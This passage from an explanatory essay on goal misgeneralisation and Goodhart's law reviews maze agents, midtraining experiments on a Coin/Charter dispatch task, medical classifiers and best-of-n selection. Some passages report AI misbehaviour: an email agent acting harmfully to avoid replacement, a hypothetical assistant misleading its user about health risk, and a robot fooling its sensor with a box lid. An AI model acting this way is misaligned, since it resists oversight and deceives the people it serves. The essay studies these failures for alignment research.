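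To find out what the critic had learned, the researchers gave it 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a visible coin and some without. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. A map of the pixels that influenced the estimates highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin.

In the next experiment, the agent could pass through the end wall. In a typical trial, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. If the actor had been pursuing whatever the critic rated highly, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it after passing through. But in all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall, it kept running right and went through.

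The actor's moves fit the goal of running right, while the critic's value estimates fit the goal of being at the wall, and neither is the intended goal. During play, only the actor's output affects what happens, so it is reasonable to say the agent's goal was to run right. An engineer who planned to train the agent further would also have reason to care about the critic, because its estimates would help determine how the actor changed.

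### Colour, shape and the red channel

A list of candidate goals can also leave out the feature the network uses. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding cases where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. The natural conclusion was that the agent had learned to pursue the colour rather than the shape.

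In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found a flaw in the test. The game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it, which made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. An agent that ignored the red line may not have been able to see it.

The researchers built a simpler five-by-five maze with no dead ends and with objects that stayed visible, which cut the time to train an agent from about 40 hours to about 40 minutes. This let them train over 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes. Within each group, the agents differed only in their random seed, a number that set the network's starting weights and the levels it trained on.

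The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line against the game's textured backgrounds. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, most of them strongly preferred the gem, which matched the original result, though several had no preference. But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went for the line and others for the gem. Most agents in both groups still moved through the maze competently.

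The explanation lies in how computers store colours. The network receives a picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a yellow line on a black background appears in the red and green grids but not the blue one. An agent can find the line using the red grid, the green grid or both, and nothing in training favours one grid over the other. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line, the preferences split roughly evenly, and many agents had no strong preference.

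Agents that favoured green lines over red ones also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line, and one preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the other. This makes sense if those agents relied on the green grid, where a red line on black is invisible and a yellow gem is not. Such an agent may only be heading for the one object it can detect, even though it seems to an observer to care about colour more than shape.

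The colour grids don't fully explain the agents' preferences. A red line on black appears in only one grid, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected agents trained on red lines to consistently prefer lines. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, those agents split about evenly, and the researchers could not say why. In a group of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable.

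Changing only the random seed can change which goal an agent learns, so the best description of what a training procedure produces may be a list of goals with rough frequencies. There can still be a fact about which goal a particular agent learned, but that goal may be something like "things that are bright in the green grid", which nobody had considered as a candidate.

### Models that already have both concepts

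A maze agent starts with random weights and has to learn any concepts it uses. A language model has already been trained on text about prices, patriotism, rules and profit before fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. It can tell the rival concepts apart, as its answers to ordinary questions about them would show. It is still uncertain which concept fine-tuning links to the behaviour.

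Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed in *Model Spec Midtraining* that earlier training can determine which goal a model learns from fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open language model, on the same chat transcripts expressing preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. These preferences were consistent with a taste for affordable things, a taste for American things, or no values beyond cheese. Before fine-tuning but after the main pretraining, in a stage called midtraining, one copy had trained on synthetic documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by pro-American values.

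The copies generalised in different directions. The one trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the one trained on documents about America endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. This result held on average over four training runs. The cheese transcripts contributed to the effect, since models trained on the documents and then given only general instruction training showed the values less strongly.

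Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced and could do something harmful to prevent it. Training on documents explaining why a model should not act this way, then fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, cut the rate of harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone lowered the rate nearly as much.

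### The dispatcher's two motives

The cheese transcripts were consistent with two values, but they did not test what happens when ambiguous training continues for a long time. *Dispatch Coin/Charter model lineage*, published in August 2026 by a researcher using the name jbostock, describes an experiment that did. In it, the model chooses between plans in an invented shipping world. The Coin policy picks the plan with the most coins, while the Charter policy follows a fixed rulebook.

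Two copies of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, each read about four million tokens of synthetic documents, where a token is a word or part of one. One copy's documents described Coin and the other's described Charter. After identical general training, both copies practised on the same 2,048 demonstrations, in all of which Coin and Charter select the same plan. The demonstrations name neither policy. The copies went through the set 32 times using LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. At intervals, jbostock tested them on 512 new cases where the policies agree and 512 where they conflict. These are the choices in the conflict cases, in percent:

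| Passes through the demonstrations | Model that read about Coin: Charter / Coin / other | Model that read about Charter: Charter / Coin / other |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 / 43 / 37 | 24 / 30 / 46 |
| 1 | 10 / 76 / 13 | 21 / 62 / 17 |
| 4 | 68 / 24 / 9 | 62 / 28 / 10 |
| 8 | 56 / 35 / 9 | 75 / 19 / 6 |
| 16 | 75 / 20 / 5 | 75 / 20 / 5 |
| 32 | 75 / 20 / 5 | 75 / 20 / 5 |

The reading made only a temporary difference. After four passes, the model that had read about Charter followed it less often than the other model did. After eight, it followed Charter noticeably more often, and by sixteen the gap was gone. At the end, both models got all 512 agreement cases right, but those scores did not indicate how they would divide the conflict cases.

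Both models mostly chose Coin after one pass and Charter after four, even though no demonstration had favoured either.

A second version of the experiment updated all the language model's weights instead of using LoRA. The two models again gave similar results, but the mixture was different, with Charter on 54% and 57% of the conflicts and Coin on about 34% and 35%. The two versions also used different learning rates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of LoRA.

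These results come from one run per condition, and Arcadia Impact warns in *Dispatch models*, its public release of models from the study, that nobody has repeated any of the training histories with another seed. Its notes on a later run, *scimt-dispatch-final-v1*, put the standard deviation between runs in earlier work at about nine percentage points on the main measure. So the six-point reversal after four passes could easily be chance, and the 19-point gap after eight is only weak evidence that the reading mattered. The convergence is more striking, but it too could be partly luck.

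### More reading, and a few contrary examples

A larger follow-up, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), reported a different result within weeks. It used a revised Dispatch task, in which the model assigns crews to voyages. Coin now means choosing the cheapest crew, and Charter means applying rules about qualifications and whose turn it is. With a model of about 110 billion parameters and 190 million tokens of midtraining, the midtraining documents largely determined which goal the model followed. After 8,192 ambiguous demonstrations, the model trained on documents about Charter followed it in 90% of conflicts between the two goals, and the model trained on documents about Coin chose the cheapest crew in 92%. A control model trained on neither set of documents chose the cheapest crew in 55% of conflicts and followed Charter in 37%.

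The amount of reading probably explains much of the difference from the August result. When Baines and colleagues gave a 12-billion-parameter model only five million tokens, close to the amount used in August, it followed Charter in 39% of conflicts after reading about Charter and 24% after reading about Coin. With 50 million tokens, the figures were 65% and 12%. But the August models also went through their demonstrations many more times and had a different task, which may explain some of the difference. Most of the September results come from one seed per condition.

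Even the strong effect was fragile. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations, or 2%, with cases where the two motives conflicted and the demonstrated choice went against what the model had read. The Charter reader's rate of following Charter fell from 90% to 13%, and the Coin reader's rate of following Coin fell from 92% to 46%. The paper describes this as a reversal in both directions, but the Coin reader was close to a tie, since it followed Charter in 38% of conflicts.

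A designer could find this encouraging, because a few cases that separate the goals can outweigh a great deal of reading. But a few mislabelled or careless examples could outweigh it too. Neither point applies when the goals are strictly confounded.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, examines a different kind of further training. Researchers trained versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, on about 340 million tokens of stories and articles in which AI systems behave either well or badly. They then trained the versions to reason about mathematics and code. After this, the version trained on good behaviour still scored better than the one trained on bad behaviour on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. The gap mostly disappeared in more realistic conversations, and on tasks where the model acted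 as an agent, neither version differed significantly on average from one trained without the documents.

This experiment did not include demonstrations that fit two goals, so it doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, but it shows that the influence of earlier reading can be narrow. OpenAI used only one type of document and left out safety training to make the effect of the reading easier to see.

### Simple for whom?

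These experiments give some support to the common expectation that training favours the simplest goal that fits the data, but only if "simple" means easy for the particular network to compute from its particular input. The maze agents did not all settle on yellow, even though colour seems simpler than shape because the pixels encode it directly. Detecting yellow requires checking two grids, and brightness in one grid was enough.

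In Dispatch, "take the most money" is a shorter instruction than a rulebook, and the models did mostly choose Coin at first. In the August experiment, they then moved towards Charter as their accuracy on agreement cases rose from about 90% to 100%. This may be because finding the largest total requires arithmetic, which a model can get slightly wrong, while many of the rules only require comparing two numbers. That is a guess the experiment was not set up to test.

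Baines and colleagues found more direct evidence while designing their version. When the crews' prices were too close together, training favored a competing motive over cost, so they widened the price differences until the cheapest crew was reliably easy to identify. This made the goal easier to identify from the text, but no simpler to state. Model size also mattered. Their smallest model, with four billion parameters, chose Coin in about 80% of conflicts after ambiguous training, regardless of what it had read.

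### What a mixed policy would do

A model that follows Charter in 75% of conflicts, chooses Coin in 20% and does something else in 5% has not learned either goal in the sense that the question assumed, but there is still a fact about how it would behave in a conflict. A glass that nobody ever drops is fragile, because it would break if somebody dropped it. Philosophers call such properties dispositions. A trained network's dispositions are unusually definite, because its weights are fixed once training stops and, together with the input, they determine how likely each output is, even for inputs that will never occur. There is a fact about what the CoinRun agent would do if the coin were in the middle of the level, even if every level it ever plays has the coin on the right.

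Which goal the system learned is then best understood as a question about how it is disposed to act when the candidate goals call for different actions, including in cases that never occur. Sometimes a single goal summarises these dispositions well, as with the large model that followed Charter 90% of the time. When no single goal does, describing the mixture is more informative.

The August models mixed the two goals by following one in some conflicts and the other in the rest. The test always took the model's most likely next token, so each conflict had a settled answer rather than a random one, and the percentages count how many conflicts went each way. For the models with all their weights updated, jbostock broke these percentages down by type of conflict. These models followed Charter in 75% and 79% of conflicts about priority but in only 32% and 36% of conflicts about qualifications.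 The overall figures of 54% and 57% are what a test set with equal numbers of each type would give. The same models would have looked fairly loyal to Charter on a test with only priority conflicts, and mostly indifferent to it on a test with only qualification conflicts. So a figure like "75% Charter" always depends on which cases are tested.

A mixture of goals can also be a trade-off between them. Baines and colleagues varied how much more the Charter crew cost than the cheapest one. The Charter reader that had seen only ambiguous demonstrations kept choosing the Charter crew as the gap grew. After seeing the 2% of contrary examples, it chose that crew less often as the gap grew.

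The mixture may instead depend on an unrelated cue. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built language models whose policy depended on the input. In one demonstration, they placed one of two strings of text in front of otherwise identical questions. Reinforcement learning on questions with one string reduced performance on the same questions with the other string to zero. One can say exactly what such a model does after each string, but it would be a mistake to ask for its overall goal.

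It also matters which behaviour counts. Baines and colleagues questioned two Charter readers, one trained only on ambiguous demonstrations and the other with the 2% that favoured Coin. Both knew the rules about equally well, recited them when asked how they would pick a crew, and expressed a similar preference for following rules over making a profit. Yet they made opposite choices in most of the actual assignments. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted phrases from Charter in its reasoning and then chose Coin anyway. Whether to examine the dispatcher's conversations or its assignments therefore depends on whether one wants to predict what it will say or which ship will sail.

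A system's dispositions also include what it would do after learning something new, such as the box-lid trick in the delivery example. For a network with frozen weights, this means looking at how it responds once the relevant information is in its input. If the system is still training, we also have to look at how training would change it, and the critic that rated the wall so highly could affect that change.

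## Correlations that break when conditions change

According to Premise 1, the two goals rank the available options the same way in every situation that arises in deployment. The delivery robot could make this false by discovering the box lid. But a system can also encounter situations where the rankings differ without looking for them. Its owners may install it somewhere new, run it for longer than in training, or act on its output in a way that changes the outcome they wanted to predict.

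Much of the evidence comes from medical classifiers and risk scores. These only label an image or estimate a probability, so "goal" is a loose word for what they track, but the problem has the same form. The designers want the system to detect a disease, and something else occurs alongside the disease in the training data. The link is a spurious correlation if it holds in that data for reasons that don't guarantee it will hold elsewhere.

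### X-rays from another hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays, then tested them on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. The 158,323 images came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% at each of the other two sources. Zech and colleagues attributed this difference to Mount Sinai's sicker patients, many of whom were too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and to a labelling method that counted reports of possible pneumonia.

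The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A network trained on images from NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. The researchers also tested a rule that ignored the images and rated every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient. It scored 0.861 on the NIH and Mount Sinai test.

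The network had probably learned to do something similar. On images from one hospital at a time, where recognising the hospital is no help, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as networks trained on either hospital alone. Recognising the hospital was also easy, and a network trained only to do that was right for more than 99.9% of images from these two hospitals. Technicians place metal tokens on patients to mark left and right, and the tokens differed between hospitals, but the network could identify the hospital without them. Most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own.

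To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at those two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
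| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the two training hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as it did at those hospitals. As the rates moved apart, its score rose at the training hospitals and fell in Indiana. The correlation clearly inflated the score at the training hospitals, but the harm it did in Indiana is less certain. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the margins of error there are wide, and in the original comparison the network trained on both hospitals did somewhat better in Indiana than the networks trained on only one.

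Using the system only where it was trained isn't enough to avoid the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell inpatient X-rays from emergency department ones without error, and pneumonia was more common among inpatients (41%) than emergency patients (33%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with their colours inverted, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand. A hospital could therefore break such a correlation by buying new scanners.

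### When the monsters are gone

Two goals that work about equally well in short episodes can lead to different behavior in longer ones, even if the rules stay the same. This happened with the shield-collecting agent that Shah and colleagues trained. The agent gained 1 point for each apple and lost 1 for each collision with a monster. Shields earned no points, but if a monster ran into an agent that had one, the collision destroyed both the monster and the shield. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and the monsters were rarely all gone before the end, so preferring shields at all times was almost as good as preferring them only when monsters were around.

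In the longer test episodes, the agent's behaviour fell between the two goals, because it partly switched to apples once the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps. More 25-step episodes would have added little, because nearly all of them would have ended before the monsters were gone.

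The training data did contain some evidence for the intended goal. The agent got points for the apples it ate and none for picking up shields. But the wrong preference reduced its score so little in 25 steps that training did not remove it.

Changes over time are harder to isolate outside a game. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a model for detecting COVID-19 on two sets of chest X-rays from the same institution. The model had an AUC of 0.76 on the set used to develop it, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on another that ran until January 2022. The pandemic changed a good deal between those dates, but the two collection periods overlapped by more than ten months, so the dates alone do not show that time caused the drop.

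Shah and colleagues use the pandemic in a hypothetical example. An AI assistant learns to arrange Alice's social life while she is happy to meet friends in restaurants. It could have learned to arrange meetings wherever Alice prefers or always in restaurants, and its bookings from before the pandemic would be the same either way. When Alice starts to prefer video calls, an assistant that learned the restaurant goal keeps booking tables, and might even mislead her about the health risk to get her to come. Shah and colleagues call the absence of a pandemic a fixed feature of training because it never varied. Training always has many fixed features, such as the absence of a major world war, and developers cannot vary all of them in advance.

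### Acting on a prediction

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one of the methods produced rules people could read, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

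Patients with both asthma and pneumonia really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked very well. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk, adds that people with asthma probably also notice breathing trouble sooner and get to a doctor faster.

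The hospitals wanted to know how much danger a patient would be in without hospital care, but the records showed how often similar patients had died with the care they received. The two might rank most patients in a similar order, but they ranked people with asthma very differently. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to admit would have sent those patients home without the treatment that had made their scores low.

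Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of patients with asthma die if they go to intensive care and 20% die if they stay at home. A model trained on the old records would predict a 5% risk of death, so the hospital would send them home, where 20% would die. A model retrained on the new records would predict a 20% risk, so the hospital would admit them again, and the next set of records would show a 5% death rate.

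None of this happened to real patients. The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a weight. The team still chose logistic regression for use on patients because nobody could tell what else the neural networks had learned. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but a person could see the weight and change it. Some twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 of the patients with a newer readable model, which learned the asthma pattern again. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected that early and aggressive treatment was again the reason.

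Testing the model on more of the same records would not have exposed the mistake. Caruana and colleagues set aside 4,352 patients for testing, but those patients had been treated under the same system of care, so a model that rated asthma as protective would have predicted their deaths better than one that rated it as dangerous.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave a general account of this kind of feedback in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. In their example, a bank judges a borrower to be risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. A low score for a patient with asthma has the opposite effect, because it makes the prediction less likely to come true.

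Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. Write D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people act on that model, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's error on a case z. The model's *performative risk* is

$$PR(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

In words, it is the average error on the data that the model brings about. The parameters appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the cases the model makes predictions about. An ordinary test uses cases from before anyone acted on the model's predictions, so it measures a different quantity.

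Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, the model predicts that an event will happen with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the feature's ordinary influence and ε is the strength of the prediction's own influence. If μ and ε are both 0.2 and X is 1, the event happens 70% of the time before deployment, and a model with θ at 0.2 predicts exactly that. Once people act on the prediction, the event happens 74% of the time even if nothing else has changed, so the prediction is four percentage points too low.

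If θ is 0.25, the model predicts 75% and the event happens 75% of the time. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*, because retraining it on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. They prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the error function is well behaved and small changes to the model cause sufficiently small changes in the data. The invented asthma example does not meet the second condition, because a small change in the score can move a patient from home to intensive care. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the guarantee to a broad class of algorithms that keep learning as new data arrive.

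A stable model can still be a poor one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding a stable model arrive at the one with the highest performative risk. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that some methods for reaching stability may also increase bias. A stable model fits the data that its own use produces, but those data may not include cases where what the model tracks differs from what its designers wanted.

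### One hundred copies of BERT

Developers usually test a model on examples set aside at random from the same source as the training data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed how much such a test can fail to reveal about a model. They trained 100 copies of BERT, a Google language model that was then among the best available, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of the small final layer that gave the answer.

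On ordinary test examples, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two copies gave the same answer about 93% of the time. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentences designed to make shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another if it reuses the same words. This often works, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On examples like that one, where guessing would be right half the time, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%. Most of them had apparently learned the shortcut to some degree, and their ordinary scores did not show which had learned it least.

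According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later researchers found that the copies fell into two groups. One group made some use of sentence structure, while the other treated a sentence more like an unordered bag of words. This split almost matched a division in the networks' weights, with each group in its own region of low training error.

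D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found similar differences in several other fields. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. For instance, they trained ten models to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting weights for the last stage of training. The models' performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on photographs from familiar types. Two of the models gave similarly reliable probabilities for every familiar camera type, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the new one.

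Fifty copies of an image classifier differed more on some tests than on others. On ordinary photographs, they averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. On a separate set of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual settings, average accuracy fell to 25.9%, but the standard deviation was only 0.2 points, so choosing a different copy would hardly have helped. D'Amour and colleagues also found that a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor guide to its accuracy on corrupted images.

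"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" distinguishes underspecification from structural failure, in which the unwanted feature improves predictions on the training distribution. The pneumonia network and the asthma rule are structural failures, because a model that ignored the hospital or the asthma pattern would have scored worse on the usual test. Two strictly confounded goals score equally on that test, so a developer could choose the intended goal without losing accuracy, but the test gives no reason to choose it. The language models in the dispatch experiment of August 2026 were in this position, since they scored perfectly wherever the two policies agreed, but their choices were split between the two policies where these conflicted.

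### Correlations that hold

A model that uses only features that cause the outcome might predict better in a new place, where other correlations may disappear. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, using 16 prediction tasks with data about health, work, education, benefits and politics. Each dataset divided naturally into populations, so they could train models on one and test them on another. They sorted the features by whether research supported a causal link to the outcome, and trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison.

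In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were at least as accurate in the new population as models that used only causal features, within the margins of error, and they were usually better. They also tended to lose no more accuracy than the causal-only models when moved to the new population. In the diabetes task, for example, Nastl and Hardt classified four of the 25 features as clearly causal: education, past smoking, sex and marital status. They classified high blood pressure as an effect of the outcome because diabetes raises the risk of it. In all five tasks that included effects of the outcome, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new population. Methods designed to automatically find causal relationships did no better than ordinary models trained on the features the researchers selected.

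One reason is that the causal features often carried too little information. In seven of the tasks, models that used only these features mostly gave the most common answer for everyone. Nastl and Hardt also suggest that the new populations may have contained the same kinds of people in different proportions. If so, the best prediction for each kind of person stays the same, and a model that has learned those predictions well will still work.

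These results count against the idea that spurious or non-causal correlations usually fail outside the training data, but they cover a particular sort of change. Salaudeen and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that a dataset can show the value of causal methods only if the unwanted correlation reverses or becomes much weaker in the new setting. Nastl and Hardt question whether the assumptions behind causal methods hold in data like theirs, but not the theory itself, and they name deaths from pneumonia outside hospital as a case where such methods may help. Their records also predate the models, so no one could have changed an outcome by acting on a prediction. They measured average accuracy, so a model could do well in their tests while being badly wrong about a small group, such as patients with asthma.

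Changing a feature directly is a harsher test. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) used data from experiments in which scientists altered individual genes, and tried to predict the activity of other genes. If the altered gene influenced the target, it remained a good predictor. If the two were only correlated, their relationship could change dramatically. Models that relied on relationships that were stable across the training data made less severe mistakes than models that pooled all the data. Similarly, high blood pressure was a useful sign of diabetes across the populations that Nastl and Hardt studied, but it might stop being one if a region began treating everyone for high blood pressure.

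Nobody has a good estimate of how often correlations break in practice. In Zech and colleagues' study, networks did significantly worse at a new hospital in three of five comparisons, and the other two showed no clear difference. Shah and colleagues say they built many of their examples to show goal misgeneralisation, so those examples are poor evidence of how common it is. They call for research that varies the fixed features of training one by one and counts how many lead to failure.

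Premise 1 requires the two goals to agree in every situation, so the designers have no guarantee if the correlation could break. That possibility doesn't make a break likely in any particular case. To judge how likely one is, the designers need to know why the two features occur together. High blood pressure accompanies diabetes largely because of how the body works, which is much the same from one region to the next. An X-ray's appearance indicated the risk of pneumonia because hospitals treated different patients and used different equipment, and administrators can change both. Patients with asthma survived because doctors admitted them, and the model was supposed to guide that decision.

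## How optimisation finds the cases where two goals differ

An X-ray classifier scores whatever images a hospital sends it, but many other AI systems compare options and choose the one with the highest score. Their choices are therefore far from a random sample of the available options. If a few options score very well on the proxy goal and badly on the intended one, a random sample will probably miss them, but a search for high scores will choose one if it finds any.

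### The best of n options

Suppose that 9,999 of every 10,000 options are ordinary. The proxy and the intended goal give each of these the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. One option in 10,000 scores 2 on the proxy but is worth −10 under the intended goal. A system draws n options at random and takes the one with the highest proxy score. It makes a bad choice whenever at least one of the n is bad, and the probability of that is

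$$1-(1-0.0001)^n$$

| Options drawn (n) | Chance of a bad choice | Average value under the intended goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.3% | 0.93 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | −0.05 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −5.95 |

A little searching helps the designers a lot, because the best of 30 ordinary options is much better than a random one. Searching further improves the best ordinary option only slightly, while the chance of choosing a bad option keeps growing. With 10,000 draws, the system usually chooses a bad option, even though bad options are still just as rare.

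Checking the proxy in advance would probably not reveal the problem, since a random sample of 300 options has a 97% chance of containing only ordinary ones. The correlation between the proxy and the intended goal is about 0.92 even across the whole population, including the bad options. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a post by the researcher Scott Garrabrant, makes the general point that options with extreme proxy scores are rare, so they can be bad without disturbing the observed correlation.

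Optimisation pressure, measured by n in this example, is how hard a process searches for the option that scores highest on a goal. More pressure does harm here only because the bad option outscores every ordinary one. If it scored 0.9 on the proxy instead, the chance of choosing it would peak at about 0.04% with ten draws and fall below one in a million with 100, because a better ordinary option would nearly always turn up. So the outcome depends on which options have the very highest proxy scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses extreme-value theory, the mathematics of largest and smallest values, to work out when drawing more samples from a language model keeps improving its answers and when it starts to make them worse.

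### Which forms of Goodhart's law survive a perfect correlation

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the effect into four kinds with different causes: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

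The regressional kind comes from noise. If a proxy score is the true value plus a random error, the options with the highest scores tend to have large errors in their favour. When the true values and the errors both follow normal distributions, the expected share of an above-average score that is real is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true value})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true value})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

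If the two variances are equal, an option that scores four points above average is worth two points above average. The option with the highest score is still the best bet. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are, in a precise sense, more common than extreme true values, the options with the top scores can get worse as their scores rise. Both effects require errors. If the proxy and the true value are perfectly correlated, the error variance is zero, the share is 1, and regressional Goodhart disappears.

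Extremal Goodhart occurs when the relationship between the proxy and the goal is different at extreme values of the proxy. It can occur even if the two correlate perfectly within the observed range. Height helps in basketball, but *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out that Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways the relationship can change. A simple rule may fit the observed range well and fail outside it, or the process that generates the data may change, as when wind exceeds the speed that an instrument can measure.

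Causal Goodhart occurs when somebody acts on the proxy directly. A teacher who alters a student's grade raises the measure of learning without adding any learning, however closely grades tracked learning before. Manheim and Garrabrant note that this requires no uncertainty or misunderstanding about how the proxy and the goal are related, because the intervention itself breaks the link. The delivery robot that holds a box lid in front of the sensor would be doing the same thing. According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, causal Goodhart does not occur when one only selects among existing cases. But when the options are plans of action, some may be interventions on the proxy.

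In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own goals exploits the proxy by causing or worsening one of the other Goodhart effects. Even a perfect correlation between the proxy and the goal therefore does not protect against an adversary that can create extreme cases or tamper with the measure.

Strict confounding therefore removes the regressional form of the problem, which is the mildest, and leaves the forms that involve options outside the data. *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls the regressional form the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever a proxy is inexact, so its absence could easily make designers overconfident.

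### Policies as points and rewards as directions

The bad option in the table was an outlier. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) shows that the intended reward can also rise and then fall in an environment without outliers, simply because there are limits to what any policy can do.

In an environment with finitely many states and actions, a policy's *occupancy measure* is a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later occurrences counting for less. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension for each pair of state and action. The points for all possible policies fill a bounded region with flat sides. The policies at its corners always take the same action in the same state.

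A reward function also gives one number to each pair of state and action, so it is a direction in the same space. A policy's expected total reward is the sum of each frequency times its corresponding reward, so it rises as the policy's point moves in the reward's direction. The angle between two reward functions measures how much they disagree. If we ignore differences that no policy could affect, the angle is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies the same way.

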